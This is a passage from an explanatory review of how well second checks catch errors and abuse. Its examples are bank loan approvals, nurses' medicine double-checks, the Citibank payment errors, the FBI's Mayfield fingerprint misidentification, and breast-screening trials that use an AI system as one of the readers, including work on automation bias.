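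Loan officers could have distorted this comparison by changing the details of a doubtful application until it no longer needed approval. The bank's system stored the original entries, so Berg repeated the calculation with those. The estimated reduction was then 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 in the equivalent calculation without this correction. In the results Berg (2014) presented at a conference, the corrected estimate was significant only at the 10% level, so this check is less decisive than the others.

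### Rejecting bad loans or discouraging them

Risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed. Berg estimates that, if all the improvement came from the rejections, about 15% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted within two years, compared with 2.5% of those accepted. The bank expected to recover roughly 70% of the value of such a loan after a default, so it would have lost about 2% a year on the rejected loans, more than its usual margin of about 1%. The second check could therefore have been worthwhile even though, as in cancer screening, most of the people it turned away were false alarms: 85% of them would not have defaulted in those two years.

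Some of the improvement may have come from deterrence instead. In the Chicago slides, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for Catholic sainthood. The advocate knew no more than anyone else and few candidates were rejected, but his presence kept people from proposing weak ones. Loan officers may likewise have stopped submitting applications they knew a risk manager would refuse. In that case, the rejected borrowers may have been less risky than the estimate suggests.

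Berg attributes the effect to the opposing incentives. The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which counts against the idea that risk managers merely made up for inexperience. It was also no larger for existing customers, whom loan officers might want to favour. However, these tests are imprecise, and the risk managers may have been better judges of risk than even an experienced loan officer. The bank also had no second reviewers on volume incentives, so the study cannot separate the effect of different interests from the effect of a second look. DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, commented at the same conference that the results were large and very robust, but that fully understanding them required knowing more about what caused them.

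### Loan officers who expect a check

Expecting a second check can also change how the first person works. This could not be tested with the mammography records, but Brown and colleagues could compare loan officers who expected a check with those who did not.

The study covered 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks between 2006 and 2013. Software first scored the firm's accounts and payment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions about its management and prospects, and the software combined the answers with its score to produce a rating from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). The loan officer could override that rating but had to give a reason. For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer then had to approve the result and could correct it. Whether a rating needed approval depended on the loan officer's rank and the amount at stake, so loan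 officers knew in advance which ratings would be reviewed.

Expecting a check did not seem to make loan officers careless or passive. They answered "average" to about as many questions and overrode the software about as often as colleagues with full authority. But they used their discretion to raise ratings more. Brown and colleagues compared each proposed rating with the one the software would have produced if the loan officer had answered "average" throughout and made no override. Loan officers added an average of 0.28 of a step to the rating when someone else had to approve it, and 0.06 when no one did. After adjustment for differences between firms and loan officers, the gap was 0.20 of a step, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full step.

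The credit officers partly anticipated this. On average they lowered the proposed ratings by 0.12 of a step, which removed about half of the extra generosity. They reversed roughly one in six overrides but usually left generous answers to the seven questions unchanged. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this. When they expected a check, they raised ratings mainly through the questions, whereas less experienced colleagues relied more on overrides.

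The comparison is less clean than Berg's because it depends largely on differences between banks. One bank required approval for nearly every rating and two required it for almost none, and those banks may have differed in other ways. Only one bank had many ratings of both kinds. Its loan officers also gave ratings that were 0.16 of a step more generous when they expected a check, but the difference fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for their experience and gender.

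The loan officers, who knew the clients, seem to have raised the ratings of firms that deserved it. Two of the banks had default records, which showed 161 defaults after 3,889 ratings. Firms whose ratings the loan officers had raised were less likely to default, and this was about equally true whether or not the rating needed approval. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable power to predict default.

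This study and the mortgage study measured different things, so their findings may be compatible. Even if the corrections themselves predict nothing, the system of review may discourage loan officers from proposing much worse ratings. Small-business lending also depends more on personal knowledge of the client, which a credit officer reading a file lacks, whereas a mortgage application consists mostly of figures that both people can see.

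People can still behave strategically when software replaces the second person. According to *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, loan officers widely manipulated the information they entered into a bank's rating model, and low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. The officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

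### Honest mistakes in payments and loans

None of this research measures how many honest mistakes a second employee catches. In the bribery games, the officials know exactly how much the favour will harm the public, so there is no mistake to find. In lending, whether a loan defaults is poor evidence of whether the loan officer made an error, because a careful officer will sometimes lend to someone who later loses their job, and a borrower may repay a loan that nobody checked properly.

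One case Berg describes comes closer. The file listed an applicant's rental income twice and gave the gross amount instead of the net. The risk manager corrected the figures and rejected the application because the remaining income was too low. Berg does not say whether the loan officer made a mistake or wanted the application to pass.

The features that make a second person useful against abuse may do little to catch slips. A risk manager with no stake in the volume of lending has good reason to look for weaknesses in an application. When an employee mistypes an account number, both the employee and the approver would want the error corrected. But the approver will find it only by comparing the entry with the invoice, and has little reason to do so when a colleague's entry looks complete.

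The lending studies cannot show how often this happens either, because every reviewer saw the first person's proposal. The Swiss credit officers let most ratings stand, but they may have copied them, or checked them and agreed. To distinguish the two, a bank could have the second employee enter the amount and account number from the invoice without seeing the first entry, for a random half of its payments. It could then compare how many wrong payments went out under each procedure.

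## Ward observation and incident reports: second checks that failed

Hospitals use second checks to catch honest mistakes much more than banks do. Two nurses often have to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving certain high-risk medicines. Neither nurse gains from a wrong dose, so the second has no reason to let one through on purpose.

### Double-checking medicines

Suppose a patient needs 150 mg of a drug that comes as 50 mg per millilitre. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the volume before looking at the syringe. In what the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* calls a "primed" check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks, "Three millilitres, all right?" This corresponds to an unblinded reading in radiology. Both checks can leave the same two signatures on the chart, so hospital records are poor evidence of how often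 the second nurse worked out the volume independently.

An older comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, according to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. That is 29% fewer errors, or one fewer for about every 1,160 medicines. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically, though it presumably matters more for chemotherapy than for a mild painkiller.

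Later reviewers were not convinced that double-checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence of lower error rates with double-checking than with single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review had not defined independent checking or looked at how consistently nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues for the stronger claim that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. But the paper suggests that poor reporting and unclear definitions may explain this result, so it remains uncertain whether the checks work. If a study didn't record what the second nurse did, it may have found no benefit because the second nurse signed without checking.

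Some comparisons are also too small to be conclusive. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier. With so few reports, the true error rate could have doubled without being detected. A nurse working alone has no colleague to notice a mistake, so some errors may have gone unreported.

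Two observational results are more favourable to double-checking. In the intensive care study, the risk of an omitted dose was 30% lower with double-checking, though this rests partly on only 11 omissions among 260 double-checked prescriptions. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* found that errors were less likely to be harmful when two people had checked the medicine. This is somewhat surprising, because hospitals often reserve double-checking for high-risk drugs. The audit examined only errors that had occurred, so it cannot show how many double-checking prevented.

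A simulation gives a better idea of what people do during a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. Just under half checked the dosage, and each of the other steps was done by fewer than 30%. The same staff spotted a median of six out of eight hazards, but 40% missed a mismatch between the names on the patient's wristband and in the electronic record. If two people had looked separately and their misses were independent, both would have missed it 16% of the time.

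An observer on a real ward could see more of routine practice, but nurses may check more carefully than usual when they know someone is watching. The observer would also find it hard to tell whether a nurse looking at a syringe is doing the calculation or merely agreeing.

A modest average benefit may therefore obscure a large difference between good and poor checks. Suppose, using invented figures, that an independent check catches 80% of the first nurse's errors and a primed check catches 10%. If a quarter of a ward's checks are independent, the ward catches 27.5% of errors. A disappointing average is not necessarily a reason to abandon double-checking, because the ward could catch far more errors by making more of its checks independent.

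### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Investigations of individual failures can show why a second person let a particular mistake through, which error rates cannot. They give little information about how often second checks fail, because people investigate the mistakes that got through and seldom count the ones a colleague stopped.

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank had instructions to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring. It also accidentally paid off their loans, three years early.

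The bank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay this interest without also paying the principal. Employees had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account so that only the interest left the bank. One person entered the payment, another checked it, and a Citibank manager approved it.

The trial judge found that all three believed they could keep the principal in the bank by entering the internal account in the field marked "principal". They also had to enter it in two other fields. The checker and the manager saw the internal account in the principal field, as they expected, and the software sent the money to the lenders. The appeal court's opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), did not change the substance of the judge's findings.

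Blinding would not have helped. A second person entering the transaction from scratch, without seeing the first person's work, would probably have filled in the same field and left the other two alone, giving the bank two matching but wrong entries. Separately written computer programs can fail together in the same way when their authors all find the same input difficult.

The bank needed someone who understood the software better, or a check that did not depend on understanding it. For example, if the software had displayed the total about to leave the bank, the manager could have compared it with the $7.8 million the bank meant to pay.

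Some lenders, owed about $559 million, refused to return the money. A court initially ruled for them, but that ruling did not stand. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup made another error in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Detecting this one required no knowledge of software. Fortune (2025) reports that a payments employee missed the mistake, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it was processed the next day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.

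No money left the bank, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). The press coverage is based on a single Financial Times report, which relied on an internal account and two people familiar with the event.

The Daily Hodl's *Third-Largest US Bank Adds $81,000,000,000,000 To Customer’s Account Balance* (2025) adds that staff had to make the payment by hand in a rarely used system, whose amount field already contained 15 zeros, and that an employee failed to correct it. This suggests how an absurd figure could get into the system, but it can't be the whole explanation, since adding zeros to 280 never produces 81.

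The second official probably did not read the amount properly, perhaps because they assumed that their colleague had. If the official had been required to type the amount from the original instruction without seeing the first entry, the two figures would probably have differed, unless the official had also left the zeros in place.

The third employee found the error by checking the account balances, which can work even when everyone who handles the payment form makes the same mistake. Shibu (2025), in *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, reports that Citi also said the payment was too large to have gone through anyway. Later safeguards reduce the damage from a failed check, though they may also give the second employee less reason to look closely.

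Lang (2025) reports in *Bank error in your favor* that the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024. Calculating a failure rate from that number would require knowing how many large payments the bank made or how many errors the second employees caught.

### The FBI's fingerprint match

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag containing detonators. The FBI matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, on 19 March and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police said the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released the next day. These dates come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

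This wrongful match may have made the specialists in Langenburg and colleagues' experiment so wary. Four experienced examiners accepted it, and the last three had prior information about the match when they began.

| Examiner | Role | Earlier conclusions known |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Made the original match | None |
| John Massey | Formal verifier, a retired FBI examiner on contract | Green's |
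| Michael Wieners | Unit chief who reviewed the match informally | Green's and Massey's |
| Kenneth Moses | Outside expert appointed by the court | The FBI's, judging by his own account |

The review's chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, attributes much of the error to the unusual similarity of the two men's fingerprints. Green had found Mayfield through a computer search of tens of millions of prints. Such a search returns the closest matches in the database, so if the right person is not in it, the examiner gets the other people's prints that are most likely to mislead. Mayfield's print shared as many as ten ridge details with Daoud's. Moses said many American laboratories were comfortable with eight matching details.

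One fingerprint examiner told the Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrongful matches in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search. These cases are hard for every examiner, whether or not they know a colleague's conclusion.

Green also let Mayfield's print influence his reading of the Madrid print. Before the computer search, he had marked seven features on the Madrid print. After seeing Mayfield's, he changed the type or position of five of them to match it more closely. Daoud's prints later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five. Green eventually listed 15 matching features, but five of them were not on Daoud's finger.

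This error came from anchoring on Mayfield's fingerprint, not on another examiner's verdict. A verifier who didn't know the first verdict could have made the same mistake when comparing the two prints side by side. To prevent it, an examiner has to record what is visible in the crime-scene print before seeing any suspect's print.

### How much did the known verdict matter?

An international panel of seven experts assembled by the FBI concluded that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners told the Office of the Inspector General that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him. He had not fully examined the prints. But he was not the formal verifier, so his admission is weak evidence about whether Massey was biased too.

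The Inspector General's investigators found too little evidence to say that the verification procedure caused the error. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes. Other witnesses said he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. The investigators also gave weight to Moses's reaching the same conclusion as Massey, because Moses had no reason to protect the FBI.

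Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He was under no pressure to please a colleague, but the FBI's opinion could still have influenced him. In a later presentation, he said that after he found eight matching features, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". This could mean that he judged the prints on their merits or that he looked for reasons to agree.

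The FBI's wider record suggests that its verifiers seldom acted as a serious check. Wieners, unit chief since 2001, had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, though his unit had made thousands of identifications. Some of this agreement may reflect careful work by the first examiners. But the FBI verified only positive matches, so the second examiner knew that the first had found a match.

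The Spanish police also knew the FBI's conclusion, but on 13 April they sent the FBI a report disagreeing with the match. Two days later, FBI laboratory staff told the bureau's Counterterrorism Division that they were "absolutely confident" in the match, without having found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield three weeks after receiving the Spanish report, without asking an examiner who was not already committed to the match to look again. Wieners acknowledged that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about the match if Mayfield's background had been different. By then, the examiners knew that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist.

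### What the FBI changed

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes the laboratory's procedures seven years later. Examiners now had to record their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's. Supervisors chose the verifier, whereas in 2004 examiners could choose their own. Verifiers also had to document their work.

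Ordinary verifiers still knew the first conclusion. But if examiners reached a conclusion about only one print in a case, as they had in Mayfield's, another examiner had to judge that print without knowing the first conclusion. The FBI did this for exclusions and inconclusive results as well as matches, so that being asked for a blind check did not imply a match. It chose the blinded examiner from a different team and supplied photographs without markings. Examiners said they could not guess the earlier conclusion.

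The laboratory had also considered putting decoy prints into cases, but found them difficult and time-consuming to prepare. Instead, it concentrated blinding on the cases where it thought a mistake was most likely.

The FBI's own accuracy research offers some support for this. When a second examiner independently judged the same pairs of prints, they caught every false match and most of the false exclusions. But a blinded examiner might still have missed the Mayfield error, because the prints were so similar.

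The culture also seems to have changed. Every examiner interviewed for the 2011 review had disagreed with a verifier at least a few times. The FBI still expected the two to discuss their differences. Because one might talk the other into agreeing, it required a blinded examination of any match that emerged from such a dispute.

### Which failures blinding could prevent

The hospital studies and the three incidents involve several causes of failure, and blinding addresses only some of them.

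| Cause | Example | Would blinding remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The second person knows the first verdict | Primed medicine checks, Wieners's review and possibly Massey's | Yes |
| Both people share a misunderstanding | The Revlon payment | No |
| The case would mislead almost anyone | The Madrid fingerprint | No |
| The second person relies on the first to have looked | Probably the $81 trillion credit | Only if they must produce their own answer |
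| The second person has too little time | Busy hospital wards | No, and it could make the problem worse |

Relying on a colleague and being influenced by a colleague's known verdict need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. A nurse who signs without looking has not been persuaded by the first nurse's calculation, so hiding it would change nothing if the second nurse could still sign without doing one. Blinded mammography avoids this problem because the second reader has to enter their own opinion. A hospital could similarly require the second nurse to write down the volume before seeing the syringe.

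An independent calculation takes longer than confirming a colleague's answer. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available among the reasons that nurses skip checks. If a ward requires independent calculations but doesn't allow time for them, more nurses may sign without checking. The ward might prevent more errors by reserving the double-check for fewer medicines and doing it properly, as the FBI did with blinded verification.

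There is little evidence that pressure caused the Mayfield error, even though the case was urgent and prominent. The Office of the Inspector General pointed out that Green had searched for matches to seven other prints from the same investigation under the same pressure without declaring any.

Another reviewer might not have helped either. FBI policy required a supervisor's written approval for any match based on fewer than 12 ridge details. Green listed 15, so the match did not need approval. If it had, the supervisor would probably have been Wieners, who knew the earlier verdicts and agreed with them.

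## Mammography trials with an AI system as one of the readers

In breast screening, an AI system trained on many past mammograms can now do part of a second reader's work by scoring new mammograms for signs of cancer. The score is based on the images, so a colleague's verdict doesn't affect it. But a radiologist who sees the score before deciding may follow it, just as second readers follow a colleague's verdict.

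### Three ways to combine a radiologist and an AI

In the first arrangement, the AI reads independently and its verdict counts as one vote. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested this at a Stockholm hospital in the ScreenTrustCAD study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and neither radiologist knew the other's verdict or the AI's. If any of the three flagged the mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They did not see the AI's score or the places it had marked until this discussion.

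In the second arrangement, the AI has no vote, but its score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports on MASAI, a randomised trial in southern Sweden that used this arrangement. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists saw the score while they read.

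In the third arrangement, software marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. MASAI also used this arrangement. When the AI gave an exam a score of 8 to 10, the radiologist read the images first without the marks and then with them. But the score was already on the screen, so even the first reading was not independent of the AI.

### The older software

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software, also marked suspicious spots. The British CADET II trial tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) explain in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* that 28 of every 30 women in the trial had their mammograms read both ways, so the two methods were tested on mostly the same cancers. One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The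 recall rate was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with two readers.

The two methods did not find the same cancers, though. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two methods together found 227 cancers, but both methods found only 170 of them. Each method found nearly 30 cancers that the other missed. A programme that used both would have found about 14% more cancers than double reading did, but it would have needed a third reader and led to more recalls.

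Azavedo and colleagues cite an estimate that CAD produced about 400 false marks for each mark on a real cancer. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether one reader with CAD was as accurate as two readers. CADET II was the only study they considered good enough to take into account, and all its readers had at least six years' experience.

Guerriero and colleagues estimated that CAD was also more expensive than a second reader, by £227 per 1,000 women even in large screening units. Dropping the second reader saved £1,176 per 1,000 women, but the additional recalls cost £764 and the equipment, maintenance and training cost £639.

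### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists without AI. Software randomly assigned each mammogram to one of the groups after the images were taken. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

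| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| PPV | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. The difference in recall rate was not statistically significant.

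The AI mostly removed the second reader for women who were unlikely to have cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% with a score of 10 still had two human readers, and they had 208 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7.

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, expecting low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, which they took as a sign that the AI had not introduced harmful automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. But the opposite error, passing a cancer because the score is low, can show up in the rate of interval cancers and not in the false-alarm rate.

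There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the researchers' aim. The trial was far too small to show a reduction of this size. If the true rates were those in the table, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

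The gain in sensitivity looks firmer (p = 0.031), but its size depends on which of the additional cancers are counted. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. On these figures, about one in seven of the additional cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, compared with about two in three in the Dutch study of blinding. Both fractions are very uncertain. If only 11 of the additional cancers were counted, sensitivity in the AI group would be about 77% instead of 80.5%.

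The other 65 may be overdiagnosed cancers or cancers that the next screen would have found anyway, and some of the difference between the groups may be chance. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers. About half of these were high grade and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is somewhat reassuring. The next screening round should help distinguish these explanations, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time if the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

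In both groups of MASAI, when two radiologists read a mammogram, the second could see the first one's verdict, so the trial compared AI support with unblinded double reading. In the Dutch study, blinding the second reader raised sensitivity from 76% to 83%, about as much as AI support did in MASAI. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, so the same gain might not appear in Sweden. Still, MASAI does not show how AI support would compare with two radiologists working independently.

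All the reading took place at one unit with 16 radiologists, most of them experienced. The trial also tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

### ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM

ScreenTrustCAD compared an AI system with blinded double reading. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of all 55,581 women, and the researchers worked out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the consensus discussion.

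| Readers | Women flagged | Recall rate after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 7.4% | 2.9% | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 8.9% | 2.8% | 261 |
| The AI alone | 5.7% | 1.5% | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 10.8% | 3.1% | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI halved the radiologists' initial readings and increased the number of cancers found by 4%. The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and missed 23 that at least one of them had. Adding the AI as a third reader increased the number of cancers found by 7.6%, a little less than the roughly 10% gained by adding a second human reader to a first.

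The result for one radiologist and the AI may slightly overstate how well they would perform, because the radiologists on the panel knew what both of their colleagues had decided. If the first radiologist missed a cancer that the second radiologist and the AI both flagged, the study counts it as found by the first radiologist and the AI. Without the second radiologist, the panel would have seen a flag from the AI alone, and it rarely acted on those. But a panel might take the AI more seriously if only one colleague had passed the image.

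The design also rules out a comparison of interval cancers, because every woman had the benefit of all three readings.

The German PRAIM study was much larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose whether to use the AI. Before making a decision, radiologists who used it saw a label on mammograms that the software had classified as clearly normal. If they judged a mammogram normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, it then showed an alert asking them to look again.

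The German programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but some bias may remain if radiologists chose to use the AI for particular kinds of cases.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites another non-randomised study with similar results, in which detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and reading workload fell by 34%. Further randomised trials are under way in Britain, Norway and Australia, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

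Researchers have also used old records to simulate an AI reader. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* describes one Norwegian scenario in which an AI replaced one of the two readers. The share of women sent to a consensus meeting rose from 8.8% to 10.4%, while the recall rate fell from 3.2% to 2.7% and cancer detection fell from 6.1 to 5.9 per 1,000. Researchers cannot tell from old records what a meeting would have decided about a woman whom only the AI flagged, although that decision matters a good deal.

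### When only the AI raises the alarm

The ScreenTrustCAD researchers later examined how the panel's decisions depended on which readers had flagged the mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the first two columns below, and the last column is their product.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled by the panel | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
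|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| The AI and two radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The panel was about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged by only the AI. Yet about twice as many cancers were found per 100 women flagged by only the AI. The panel also recalled women flagged by two radiologists more often than women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, although cancer was ten times as common among the recalled women whom a radiologist and the AI had flagged.

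The panel seems to have given colleagues' opinions too much weight and the AI's too little. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two human readers had seen nothing suspicious made the panel more inclined to dismiss the AI's flags. That would be the familiar influence of a first verdict, except that the panel followed "normal" verdicts from people and disregarded an alarm from a machine.

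The figures don't prove that the panel was wrong. It may have pursued the few AI flags that clearly warranted it and correctly dismissed the rest, which would also give a high PPV. The AI may also respond to signs that radiologists find hard to see, in which case the panel would have seen little evidence for the flag when it looked at the image again.

To settle this, researchers need to know how many of the dismissed women later developed cancer. Subtraction from the published totals gives 1,898 women flagged by the AI alone. The panel recalled 87 of them, 19 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 1,811. If 1% of those dismissed had cancer, the panel would have missed about 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 it found. The researchers planned to count the interval cancers after further follow-up.

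Human panels also dismiss correct flags from human readers. In the Danish screening study, radiologists discussing their disagreements dismissed 9 cancers that the first reader had flagged.

Radiologists in the MASAI trial often overruled the AI, although they were instructed to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest AI scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the safety analysis, they recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The analysis was done too early to show what happened to the other 301.

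Some evidence suggests that radiologists miss cancers that an AI can detect. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes women whose mammograms were flagged by an AI but not by radiologists, and who were later diagnosed with interval or other cancers. About 17% of those tumours were larger than 20 mm. This suggests that some of the AI's apparent false alarms are early signs of cancer, but not how likely a dismissed flag is to be one. A screening programme would need that figure to decide how many dismissed flags to follow up.

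### Radiologists who see a wrong AI rating

Radiologists can rely far too much on an AI's suggestion if they see it before forming their own opinion. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but were chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave participants a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

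| Radiologist's experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct grade, but they were still wrong more than half the time. De Vries and colleagues cite this experiment when they warn that human readers who can see an AI's verdict will probably be influenced by it. The Scottish screening records showed a similar pattern between people, with less experienced readers agreeing most with their seniors.

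The drop of 37 to 60 percentage points probably overstates the danger in screening. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade anyway. A wrong grade also does not always change the decision about recall, since neighbouring grades can lead to the same decision. As in the skin-biopsy trial, the participants were judging test cases, so their mistakes could not harm a patient.

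The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study seem to have trusted the AI too much, and the ScreenTrustCAD panel seems to have trusted it too little. The order in which they received the opinions may explain the difference. Dratsch and colleagues' participants saw the AI's suggestion first, and no colleague contradicted it. The ScreenTrustCAD panel saw the AI's flag after two colleagues had already judged the woman normal. Both groups may have leaned towards the first verdict they were given. This remains a guess, because none of the experiments described here varied the order while keeping the AI and the cases the same.

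### Hiding the AI's verdict from the reader

Only the first arrangement, in which the AI's result stays hidden until the radiologist has recorded their own, gives a programme two independent readings, and they remain independent only until the discussion. The radiologist and the AI can still miss the same cancers, as blinded radiologists do. But Dembrower and colleagues found that a radiologist and the AI together flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, and concluded that people and the AI detect somewhat different signs. If so, an AI could be a more useful second reader than another radiologist of the same accuracy.

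An alert that appears after the radiologist has decided, like the one in PRAIM, comes close to this. It keeps the radiologist's first verdict independent, provided the software records that verdict and nothing has already hinted at the AI's result. The Dutch programme now also shows radiologists its technologists' warnings only after they have decided.

MASAI's gain was large and ScreenTrustCAD's was modest, but the difference is not good evidence for showing radiologists the AI's output, because the two studies used different AI systems and different kinds of ordinary double reading as a baseline. The baseline pairs of radiologists were unblinded in MASAI and blinded in ScreenTrustCAD.

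A fair comparison of blinded and unblinded AI use would keep the AI system the same and randomise whether the radiologist sees its output before deciding. MASAI did not do this. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results when its interval-cancer findings came out, so no randomised screening trial had reported such a comparison by then.

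The closest evidence comes from test sets. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists' readings of 758 mammograms with and without AI support. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer.

| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI support | The AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 78% | 69% |
| Specificity | 67% | 85% | 96% |

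With AI support, the radiologists flagged 23 fewer cancers and raised 69 fewer false alarms, which brought their results closer to the AI's on both measures. Whether that is an improvement depends on the setting. These radiologists flagged far more women than they would in ordinary screening, where the same images had originally been read with a specificity of 96%, so the AI may only have corrected for the unusual test conditions. The study did not include the arrangement most relevant here, in which the radiologist decides first and the programme then combines that decision with the AI's.

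*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used another test set and had the second reader make the final decision. Its results suggest that second readers add less after an AI than after a person.

| First reader | Sensitivity of the first reader | Sensitivity of the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% |

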